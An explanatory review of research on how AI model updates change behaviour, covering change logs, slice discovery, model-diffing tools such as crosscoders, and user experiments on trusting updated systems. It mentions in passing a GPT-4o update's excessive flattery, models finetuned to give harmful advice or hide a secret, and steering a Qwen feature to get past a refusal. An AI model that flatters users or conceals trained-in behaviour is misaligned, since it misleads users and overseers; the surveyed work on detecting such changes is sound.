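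The automatically generated names for groups of images can be wrong. If a third of the images in a group called "black-and-white photographs" are in colour, the measured change in accuracy may not apply to black-and-white photographs. A person therefore looks through the examples, corrects the name, and estimates how many images in the group fit the name and how many of all the images that fit the name are in the group.

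A small random sample is enough for the first estimate. For the second, the developer has to find matching images outside the group, which may be very rare in a large dataset. The software ranks the outside images by how well they match the name, picks more of the likely ones for labelling, and corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. If the name doesn't fit the group well, the developer can delete the group or redraw it by retraining the software on the new labels.

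The finished log is a web page where users can search for slices by text or image, sort them by size or change in performance, and look at the examples. Users can add a slice if their kind of case is missing.

Eyuboglu and colleagues applied the process to six commercial systems. Three of them, from Google, Microsoft and EveryPixel, tagged images, and the updates spanned November 2020 to February 2022. The researchers found 113 slices of images and, after correcting for the number of tests, counted 63 significant declines, 52 of them larger than 5 percentage points.

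Google's service improved overall, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. Its accuracy at tagging people fell by 40.9 points when they were playing baseball, by 20.8 points when they were skiing or snowboarding, and by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs. The drop on black-and-white photographs would have badly affected a newspaper that used the service to search its archive. Microsoft's service also improved overall, but its accuracy at tagging horses in old black-and-white photographs fell by more than 10 points.

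EveryPixel's accuracy fell by half a point overall, so its declines don't fit the researchers' description of all 63 as cases where an update helped on average but hurt a slice. The evidence for the three language models, from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21, is much weaker. GPT-3's average score rose by 0.15 on geography and fell by 0.05 on basketball, but those slices held only 52 and 57 questions. None of the 11 declines on question-answering slices was statistically significant.

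### How complete such a log can be

Eyuboglu and colleagues also measured how much of the inconsistency their slices explained. They predicted D for each case from the slices it belonged to, then compared the size of the prediction errors with the total variation:

r² = 1 − (average of (D − predicted D)²) ÷ σ²

A value of 1 would mean that the slices fully explained which cases improved and which got worse. The image slices explained 16.7% of the inconsistency for EveryPixel, 12.4% for Google and 5.3% for Microsoft. Most of the inconsistency remained unexplained even after a research team had searched for slices with purpose-built software. The researchers conclude that collecting a comprehensive set of slices is difficult and that users need to be able to add their own.

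A log can be useful even when this figure is low. In the readmission example, all 20 new errors fall among the 200 elderly patients. Suppose the 50 errors the update fixed were all among the other 800. From a single entry, "less accurate on elderly patients", the doctor would know where to start checking. Yet by the formula above, this entry explains only about 6% of the inconsistency. The doctor can't use it to predict which elderly patients the system will get wrong, since the system is still right about nine in ten of them.

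A log can explain much of the inconsistency between two versions and still omit a slice that matters to a particular user. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the groups they already know users care about before they search for unknown ones. A hospital's records contain every patient's age, so the developer of the readmission system can compare the two versions by age group without discovery software. Eyuboglu and colleagues recommend that real change logs include such predefined slices, though they studied only discovered ones.

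It is harder to know which groups to test when a service has many customers. A data scientist at a cloud company, one of eight professionals the researchers interviewed for 45 minutes each, said the task would be easy with a single user because the team could ask what that user needed. Five of the eight built models for others to use, and three built products on other companies' models. All five model builders said they usually notified users of updates, but the people receiving such notices found them vague. One developer said their project "definitely does not have an internal test set", so the team had no way to discover new errors before its customers did.

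The interviewers demonstrated a log for Google's service, and all eight participants agreed that such a log could lead them to reject an update. But nobody used the log to make an actual decision, and nobody tried the naming phase. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether people who read such a log make better decisions.

### Describing how a language model behaves differently

An update to a language model can also cause trouble without making any answer wrong. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives an example from Python, where programmers often put small examples with expected results, called doctests, inside their code, and these double as tests. When working on a file, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. "Deletes doctests" would be a good change log entry because a programmer could act on it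 at once.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar changes in a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Some versions added explanatory text when asked for code only, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss such changes, and a developer can only test for the ones she thinks of.

Researchers have therefore built tools that find differences without being told what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested one that needs only the models' outputs. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in one sentence of the form "version A does X more than version B". The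 paper compared this with a method that runs the answers through a separate model and looks for patterns inside that model that one version's answers trigger more often.

To check the sentences, they had a language model apply each one to 500 new pairs of answers and calculated two numbers:

Frequency = (pairs where the behaviour appears) ÷ (all pairs)

Accuracy = (pairs where the sentence names the right version) ÷ (pairs where the behaviour appears)

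The researchers applied both methods to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. The preview version used more tables and mathematical notation, while the stable version was more conversational. They confirmed the difference in tables with a direct count, finding them in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

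They also tried the methods on two models with known changes. Training on risky financial advice had made one model give harmful advice, and both methods found this, although the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs. Training had made the other model assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this because the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts. With real updates, nobody knows the full list of differences, so a developer can't tell how many a method has missed. She is more likely to find them if she chooses prompts close to what her users ask.

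Kempf and colleagues did not run tests with users, and it's unclear how much such descriptions would help someone decide when to trust the new version. A user could know that it draws more tables and still not know which inputs it gets wrong. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) comes closer to showing this by searching for contexts where one model predicts text better than another. But some of the contexts it finds, such as the word "were" in "if you were", are too narrow to help with most users' decisions.

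### Comparing the models from the inside

A developer who has the models themselves can also compare how they reach their outputs. If both versions are simple enough to read, a person can do this by eye. For other classifiers, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compare how much each version relies on each input. To measure this for one case, they replace an input, such as a patient's age, with its average value and see how far the model's score falls. The size of the fall is the input's attribution, φ. The change between versions is then:

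Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)

The result for each case is a list of inputs that gained or lost influence. Hemmat and Fatemi tried this on 45 pairs of models, using five standard types of classifier and three small datasets. In five pairs with only cosmetic changes, such as a different search procedure, the ten most influential inputs stayed the same. In some pairs with substantial changes, the size of the change in attributions (the influence assigned to each input) had a correlation of up to 0.998 with the change in the models' scores. This correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the method calculates the attributions from those same scores.

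The tests involved no language models and no users. In the readmission example, the method could show that the new version gives less weight to age, but not whether that makes the system wrong about elderly patients. The developer would still have to check the answers.

Researchers compare language models by their internal activity, because the models have no short list of inputs to compare. This is what "model diffing" originally meant, and the term comes from the tools programmers use to see which lines of code have changed. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a crosscoder, an extra network that learns to break down the internal activity of two models into a common set of features. A feature is a recurring pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable idea. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that the models share, so the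 researchers reserved part of the set for features that only one model has.

The researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pieces of activity from two models processing the same text. An automated system then described each feature in words. To test the method against known answers, the researchers made artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder recovered more of these than earlier designs did, but it generally raised more false alarms too.

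With real models, they checked features by steering, which means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. One feature found in Alibaba's Qwen3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 seemed to represent alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. The method also found the feature again in all five repeat runs.

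Producing a change log this way would still take a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an account of the research for general readers, one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. The experiments compared models from different companies, not successive versions of one model, and didn't involve users. Anthropic suggests the tool might have caught the excessive flattery introduced by an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't test this.

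Other studies compare a model before and after extra training, which is closer to an update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested an improved crosscoder on ten models that researchers had altered in known ways. The new design found the relevant change in all ten, while an earlier one found it in six. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe in plain language how their own training had changed them. *Imprint Reader* (2026) uses a single separate model to read the changes in another model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and describe their effect. The output is already close to an entry in a change log, but it is more reliable for some updates than for others.

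Most of these tests used narrow changes, such as training a model on one topic or teaching it to hide one secret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that such changes are unusually easy to find. An AI agent given the differences in internal activity identified the general aim of the extra training in 91% of the altered models. But the researchers found little or no trace of broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot. Major chatbot updates usually involve broad training, so success on narrow changes is weak evidence that these methods would work on such updates.

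## Whether telling or showing people what changed improves their decisions

A developer who knows how a new version differs from the old one can describe the differences in writing or demonstrate them. No published randomised experiment seems to have given a change log to only some users after an update and compared how well each group performed with the system. In the closest experiment, researchers told people that an aid's error rates had changed. Other studies tested written descriptions of a system that didn't change. The one good test of side-by-side demonstrations gives the clearest sign that showing people a change helps them judge it.

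### What a change log is worth

In the example based on Bansal and colleagues' box-sorting game, an update fixes 20 old errors per hundred boxes and introduces 15 new ones. A player who keeps her old habits earns $0.20. The table shows what she would earn after reading different change logs if she understood each one and followed it exactly.

| What the player learns | Accepted, AI right | Accepted, AI wrong | Checked | Earnings per 100 |
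|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| "Now 85% accurate", so she accepts everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | $1.00 |
| The 20 fixes only | 85 | 15 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 10 of the 15 new errors | 65 | 5 | 30 | $1.80 |
| All 15 new errors | 65 | 0 | 35 | $2.60 |
| All 15 new errors and the 20 fixes | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |

The accuracy figure helps her a little if she takes it as a reason to accept everything, because she stops checking the 20 boxes that the AI now gets right. A log that lists only the fixes has the same effect. With either one, she still loses $2.40 on the new errors and earns far less than the $3.20 she made with the old version.

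Knowing about a new error saves her the 16-cent penalty for accepting it, while knowing about a fix earns her only 4 cents more. An incomplete list of new errors can therefore be worth more than a complete list of fixes. Knowing about ten new errors adds $1.60 to her earnings, while knowing about all 20 fixes adds $0.80.

A real log would describe slices, and most slices contain some cases the AI still gets right. Suppose an entry covers 30 of the boxes she trusts, including all 15 new errors. She checks all 30 and earns $2.00, less than with an exact list but ten times what she earned without a log. If the entry covered all 80 boxes she trusts, she would check everything and earn nothing.

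Whether a slice is worth checking depends on how often the AI errs there. With the game's payoffs, checking is worthwhile only where the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. In the readmission example, the new system errs on about one in ten elderly patients. Under those payoffs, a doctor who read "less accurate on elderly patients" and began checking all of them would do worse than if she had kept accepting the system's advice. Checking them all would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision did more than nine times as much harm as a right one did good, which is quite possible in a hospital. A useful entry therefore gives both the slice and its error rate, so that users can judge whether checking is worthwhile given their own stakes.

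*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* proposes "update cards" that would include such information. The cards would list new performance figures, shifts in the makeup of the training data, and changes in the model's biases and error boundary. In the box game, the entry on the error boundary would be the most useful. The paper calls it doubtful that developers could keep such cards up to date for a system that changes every other day, and warns that the extra reading could overload people who are already making hard decisions.

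### Telling people that the errors have changed

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports the nearest experiment to a test of a change log. In it, 70 people at a Canadian university looked for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Partway through, the researchers changed how readily the aid did this, without changing its overall accuracy. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their error counts.

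| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mine-free images that the aid marked | 12% | 24% |
| Mines that the aid missed | 22% | 10% |
| Images that the aid got right | 83% | 83% |
| Rectangles that marked a real mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that hid a mine | 20% | 12% |

Every participant used both settings, and half started with each. Before each block of trials with the aid, the researchers told one group which setting the aid was on and what percentage of false alarms to expect. They told the other group nothing about error rates. During a block without the aid, they told everyone that it was being recalibrated, so the study roughly compares a specific message with a bare notice of recalibration.

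The informed group said they trusted the aid more, and they reported mines about as readily on both settings, whereas the uninformed group reported more mines when the aid marked more images. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from empty seabed. Across both groups, people got 81% of images right with the aid on the low setting and 82% on the high one, no better than the 84% they got without it in their second block, after some practice.

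This is only weak evidence against change logs, because the message covered how often the aid raised false alarms but not which kinds of image caused them. It also gave 12% and 24% as shares of all trials, when they were shares of the mine-free images, so people heard rates twice as high as the true ones. A more useful message would have used the last two rows of the table to tell people that, after a switch from the low to the high setting, they should check rectangles more carefully and worry less about unmarked images.

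The wording of an error rate may also affect people's decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Some read that the AI was 20% wrong, others read that it was 80% correct, and others got no figure. The study concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Developers could likewise present accuracy as an error rate in a change log, with no extra work.

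### Describing where an AI fails

Experiments that use only one version of an AI can show whether people make better decisions when they know where it fails, but not whether people would drop habits formed on an earlier version, because the participants had no such habits.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of an AI's behavior on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each of the 225 participants did one task with 30 items. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with a warning beside items from two groups on which the AI did poorly. One warning read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the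 five in one weak group and one of the five in the other.

People who had the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone on two of the tasks, probably by 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds. But a developer deciding whether to write such warnings needs to compare people who saw them with people who saw only the AI's answers. The overall accuracy of those two groups didn't differ significantly in any task, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

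The AI often confused red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI. The warning removed this harm because people could tell the two species apart once they had a reason to look.

With the fake reviews, the warnings had no detectable effect on the groups of reviews they described. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either genuine or fake, participants could have been right about 80% of these by always reversing the AI's answer, but they didn't do this. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Most people can't recognise a fake review by looking harder, so a warning alone leaves them without a better answer. A change log for such a task would have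 to include advice on what to do when the AI is probably wrong, such as reversing its answer or asking a colleague.

People needed practice to use the warning, even when it appeared next to the item. In the review task, those who saw warnings started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, then gained roughly 0.6 percentage points with each review. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, users will gain less from a change log that they read once and have to remember, at least at first.

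Cabrera and colleagues also argue that the warnings led people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, because its failures seemed limited to known cases. Their tests don't establish this, since the significant differences on those items were in comparisons with people who had no AI. If the argument is right, a change log that lists some new errors might make users less watchful for the ones it omits. The warnings had no significant effect on how helpful or trustworthy people found the AI, so asking for their opinions would not have revealed the improvement on woodpeckers. The researchers suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, but they didn't test this.

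Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, studied what happens when a description is sometimes misleading. They asked 272 American adults to judge from survey data whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more for a bonus, learning the right answer after each. The AI was right about 80% of these people.

| Information that participants saw | Correct decisions |
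|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Suggestion, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last group received the information most like what a change log provides. The researchers produced it by training a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict where the AI would be wrong. People who reached the same end point in the tree counted as similar. The tree had 517 nodes, so participants saw only the resulting accuracy figure.

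People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than people with no AI. However, the researchers recruited the group with no AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They don't report testing whether total scores differed from those of people who saw only the AI's suggestion. People who saw its accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the suggestion, or one more correct decision in 40.

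Eight of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and the researchers had chosen these so that four came with a low accuracy figure and four with a misleadingly high one. A low figure cut the odds that people accepted a wrong suggestion by about 45% compared with seeing the suggestion alone, while a high figure raised those odds by about 88%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and overreliance didn't change significantly across the eight cases. The benefit came from the other 32 cases, where people who saw the figures were more willing to accept right suggestions.

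People therefore use accuracy figures for slices, even when the figures mislead them. If a developer leaves old figures in place after an update, those figures could mislead people in the same way wherever the new version is less accurate. A doctor who reads that the system is 97% accurate on elderly patients, when only the previous version was, might check its output less than a doctor with no figures. Behzad and colleagues tested one unchanging model, so the amount of harm outdated figures would do is unknown.

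### Teaching people through examples

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) went beyond written descriptions, using short lessons to teach people when to rely on an AI. In each lesson, participants work on a case with the AI's answer available, then learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read that the case belongs to a larger group, such as uncongested highways at night, and whether to use or ignore the AI on that group. The lesson also shows how accurate people and the AI are on the group and offers more examples to browse. At the end, participants repeat the lessons they got wrong.

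The choice of lessons is especially relevant to updates. Mozannar and colleagues looked for slices where people's existing habits cost them the most, using answers from 25 people who had done the task with and without the AI. For a slice, the value of a lesson is the sum, over its cases, of:

(loss if people keep their habits) − (loss if they follow the advice)

A developer could rank the entries in an update's change log in the same way, using the habits people learned on the old version. In the box game, this would put the new errors ahead of the fixes. The researchers didn't apply their method to an update.

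They tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. During the task, some participants also saw advice to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell in one of the slices. The traffic-light study had 50 people in each condition.

| | Traffic lights, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
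|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

For traffic lights, the lessons improved the joint performance of people and the AI. Accuracy was 5.4 points higher than when people used the AI without lessons, a statistically significant gain. People also took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8, not counting the time spent on the lessons.

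Everyone, including the group without lessons, received a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of photograph, such as 62% with one to four traffic lights in view and 90% with more than five. People who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. This suggests that accuracy figures alone may not be enough, though we can't tell how much the card helped because every group had one.

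It's less clear which part of the lessons mattered. Another group practised on examples from slices found by an older method, with feedback but no written rules, and scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than no lessons. The researchers take this as a sign that their own slices made the difference, but the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

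For the exam questions, the lessons had no effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5 did so much better than the participants that there was less to gain from teaching them when to ignore it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which often revealed that the answer was uncertain. The recommendations didn't help either. People who saw them without the lessons scored about five points lower than people with the AI alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

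Mozannar and colleagues summarise an earlier study by the same group, in which participants had to describe in their own words the kinds of input the AI handled badly. Only about half got them right, and those who did performed significantly better. Giving people the description might spare the other half from having to work it out. Based on the traffic-light study, developers should attach a few worked examples to each important entry in a change log. But its participants started with only the general reliance habits that people bring to any AI, so users with a year of experience to unlearn might take longer to learn the lessons.

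### Showing the old and new versions side by side

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, ran an experiment in which the AI actually changed. Their 280 participants trained a software agent that moved around a gridworld, a board of squares with coloured balls and patches of lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move. Participants took a quiz on these rules and played three practice games themselves, so they could recognise good play.

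Training took five rounds. In each, the participant watched the agent play and corrected moves she disagreed with. The system then picked an update from a set of six agents that the researchers had trained in advance to value the balls and lava differently. It chose among those closest to the current agent, taking the one that agreed best with all her corrections so far. This could make the agent worse, and the researchers told the participants so. They presented the update to each group differently:

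- One group read a notice that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically.
- A second group saw the old and new versions play the board that the participant had just corrected.
- A third group saw both play a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- A fourth group saw both play the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept the update or keep the old version. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen version had the higher average score over all 18 boards.

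People who saw the most contrasting board made the most correct choices. When the update was harmful, they judged it correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The second group did worse than chance, accepting most of the harmful updates. When the update was an improvement, the two groups differed little.

The ranking reversed when the researchers asked only which version played better on the corrected board. Unsurprisingly, people who had seen that board did best, since they had watched the very comparison they were asked about. When the update was an improvement, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board. But the corrected board also makes updates look better than they are overall. Among people who only read a notice, 74% of updates improved play on the board they had just corrected,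 while 65% improved average play across all boards. A chatbot user who tests a new version on the prompt that failed last week runs the same risk, because the new version may fix that prompt and still be worse at the rest of her work.

The test statistics are too large for one result per participant, so the researchers apparently counted each choice as an independent observation. One person's choices tend to be similar, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported probabilities suggest. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap on harmful updates.

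After five rounds, people who had seen contrasting boards had agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for people who had seen random boards and 8.11 for people who had only read notices. The 0.75-point difference between contrasting and random boards is the fairer estimate of what the contrasting boards added, because people in both groups could refuse an update. The gap with the notice group is more than twice as large, but it overstates the benefit. That group had to accept every update, including harmful ones, and some of them might have kept a better agent if they could have refused. The paper reports no significant difference in final scores between people who saw contrasting boards and people who saw the boards they had corrected.

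At the end, each participant chose whether to play a last game herself or let the agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. The people who had seen contrasting boards chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group, and only on a test that looked for a difference in the predicted direction. Only in the contrasting-board group did people who chose the agent have better agents than those who didn't, which is a better sign of appropriate reliance. Solomon and colleagues report who chose the agent and how good the agents were, but not the scores in the last game, which would have been the most direct measure of joint performance.

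The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, with ratings of 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for the random one. People who saw the corrected board gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups when asked whether the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. A developer who chose a demonstration by asking users would probably pick the corrected board, even though people who saw it accepted most of the harmful updates.

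### Choosing which case to show

The researchers needed the true score of both versions on every board to find the most contrasting one. A computer can calculate these scores in a game with fixed rules, but developers often lack right answers for real cases. They could instead look for cases where the two versions behave most differently, as earlier work on comparing agents has proposed, but a large difference in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality.

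Showing people the board where the two versions differ most can also mislead them. Suppose an update scores 10 points higher than the old version on one board and one point lower on each of the other 17. It is worse on average, but the board with the greatest contrast shows it winning easily. In the experiment, this board usually led people to the right judgement, but a developer promoting an update could always pick a case where it did well. Showing the update's largest gain next to its largest loss would guard against this, though Solomon and colleagues didn't test it. They do suggest pairing the corrected case with a contrasting one, so that users can see both that the agent has incorporated their feedback and what else has changed.

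Randomly chosen cases are harder to manipulate but usually uninformative. In the readmission example, the new system makes 20 new errors per 1,000 patients. If the developer showed the doctor five random patients, the chance of including even one new error would be only about 10%. She would need to see 35 for an even chance. The developer therefore has to choose cases deliberately, from patient groups where a comparison of the two versions has already shown that the new one does worse.

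Participants in the gridworld could see which version played better because they knew the rules and watched the whole game. A demonstration for the doctor would have to show past patients and their outcomes. For instance, it might show a 79-year-old who returned to hospital within two weeks, and whom the old system had flagged but the new one had not.

One such case would show the doctor what kind of error to expect but not how common it is, so she might conclude that the new system is useless for elderly patients. A written error rate next to the case could prevent that, and the case might make the rate easier to remember. No experiment has yet tested the two together after an update.

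## What happens when the explanations change with the model

Many AI systems give an explanation with each output, such as a list of the features that influenced it most. An update can change these explanations even when the output stays the same. Suppose the old readmission system predicted that a patient would return to hospital, and listed her heart failure and an earlier admission as the main reasons. The new version makes the same prediction but lists her postcode and the day of her discharge. The doctor can see that the explanation has changed, but can't tell whether the new version is better or worse.

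This can happen because features often carry overlapping information. A model that adds up weighted features can shift weight from one to another without its score crossing the cut-off.

### The mushroom and loan experiments

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how people react to such changes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 30 cases with an AI's help. After 15 cases, the researchers announced that the model was being updated, gave participants a questionnaire and made them wait ten seconds before starting the other 15. For each case, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer.

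Everyone used the same model before the update. Afterwards, three groups used three different models, but the researchers had picked cases on which all the models gave the same answers. Only the highlighted features differed. To measure how much they differed, the researchers used feature agreement:

Feature agreement = (features in both the old and new top k) ÷ k

Here k is 2. In one experiment, the task was to say whether a mushroom was poisonous. For many of the poisonous ones, the old model's reasons were a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. In such a case, agreement would be 0.5 if the new model's reasons were close gills and habitat, and 0 if they were habitat and how densely the mushrooms grow. Average agreement over the 15 later cases was 1.0 in the high-similarity group, 0.6 in the medium group and 0.1 in the low group.

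The researchers made the new models by retraining on skewed data. For example, when nearly all the training mushrooms have smooth caps, cap surface no longer helps the model tell them apart, so it relies on other features. A real update could have the same effect if the newly collected data were unrepresentative.

The mushroom experiment had 361 participants after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. Few people know what makes a mushroom poisonous, so participants could see that the reasons had changed but could hardly judge whether the new ones made sense. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments on whether borrowers would default on a loan. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated loan amount, income and credit score as the most relevant features. They had rated the borrower's state, the month of the loan and the month of the borrower's first credit account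 as the least relevant.

Two loan experiments varied how closely the new model's reasons matched the old model's. Agreement between the old and new reasons was 1.0 in the high-similarity groups, 0.5 in the medium groups and below 0.1 in the low groups. In one experiment, with 394 people, the old reasons were irrelevant, and the new ones were more sensible the less they matched the old ones. In the other, with 412 people, the old reasons were sensible and the less similar new ones were irrelevant.

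### Trust changed, but adoption did not

The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Learned the old model" means answering all three questions about the old model's rules correctly, just before the update.

| | Mushrooms | Loans, reasons became sensible | Loans, reasons became irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
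| Perceived change in reasons, everyone | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.43) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.69) | No reliable effect |
| Perceived change, learned the old model | 0.43 (−0.02 to 0.87) | 0.98 (0.61 to 1.38) | 0.48 (0.05 to 0.93) |
| Stated trust, everyone | No reliable effect | 0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| Stated trust, learned the old model | No reliable effect | 0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
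| Satisfaction, everyone | No reliable effect | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |
| Satisfaction, learned the old model | No reliable effect | 0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |
| Adoption of the AI's answers | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

People who had learned the old model noticed the change best, but they were a minority. The old model's explanations followed only three simple patterns, such as "smooth cap and close gills, so poisonous", and participants saw them repeatedly over 15 cases in the first phase. Even so, only about 28% of participants across the three experiments answered all three questions correctly. Many real users may know their system's usual explanations no better, which would leave them little to compare new ones with.

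In the loan experiments, stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new reasons fitted common sense and fell when they didn't. The AI gave every group the same answers, so it was equally accurate for all. An update can therefore make users more confident just by giving more plausible reasons. If the new readmission system cited heart failure where the old one cited postcodes, the doctor would probably like it better, even if it made more errors on her elderly patients.

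Adoption, the share of final answers that matched the AI's, didn't reliably change in any experiment, even among people who had learned the old model. Adoption is an imperfect measure, since people sometimes agree with an AI by coincidence. One possible reason for the result is that people pay little attention to explanations when they decide. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often didn't consider an explanation in detail, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. But inattention can't be the whole reason, because participants in these experiments read the explanations closely enough for their stated trust to change.

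### Taking a changed model for a better one

Wang and Yin also used path analysis to look for the steps by which new reasons might affect trust. This method fits several regressions together to see whether an effect could pass through intermediate steps. The analysis makes most sense for people who knew what the old model did, so they included only those who had answered all three questions correctly. That left 98 people in the mushroom experiment, and 112 and 120 in the loan experiments.

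In all three experiments, people who perceived a larger change in the reasons were more likely to think the model had become more accurate. They had no evidence for this, because nobody told them whether any answer was right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to improve the model, as they do with new versions of most products, and take a larger change as a sign of a larger improvement.

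In the mushroom experiment, people who thought the model had become more accurate also trusted it more, were more satisfied and adopted more of its answers. In the loan experiments, trust and satisfaction depended more on whether the new reasons fitted what people already believed. People also judged the model less accurate when its reasons became irrelevant, but there was no matching gain when the reasons became sensible, perhaps because people had expected sensible reasons all along.

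The link between perceived change and perceived accuracy is only a correlation. Participants rated both on the same questionnaire, marking how much they agreed that the new model used "very different features" and seemed "more accurate". Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both.

The link also had little visible effect on trust overall. In the mushroom experiment, less similar reasons didn't raise trust, and Wang and Yin suspect that an opposing effect cancelled the gain. The loan results fit this too. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 when the reasons became sensible and fell by 0.39 when they became irrelevant. If change in itself made people like a model more, the rise should have been larger than the fall.

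The gridworld experiment offers some support for the idea that people assume updates help. Solomon and colleagues attribute participants' acceptance of harmful updates to a default belief that updates improve the system. However, the board that participants had just corrected also tended to make updates look better than they were.

### What the experiments could not test

Wang and Yin isolated the effect of the reasons by keeping the AI's answers the same. Keeping the answers the same also ruled out new errors, the main danger of an update, because a new error requires the new version to answer differently from the old one. The results therefore can't show whether changed reasons help people find new errors.

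Changes in the explanations might help people adapt if they occurred mostly on cases where the AI had got worse. A doctor who saw "postcode" listed as the reason, where she was used to seeing "heart failure", might look at the patient again and catch the mistake. But if the explanations changed just as often on cases the AI still got right, she would waste time rechecking those cases. If they stayed the same on the new errors, she would get no warning.

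Participants also received no feedback, so they couldn't learn which reasons went with mistakes. The AI correctly classified 10 of the first 15 mushrooms and 12 of the last 15. Wang and Yin measured how often people adopted the AI's answers, not whether they adopted the right ones, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well people and the AI performed together.

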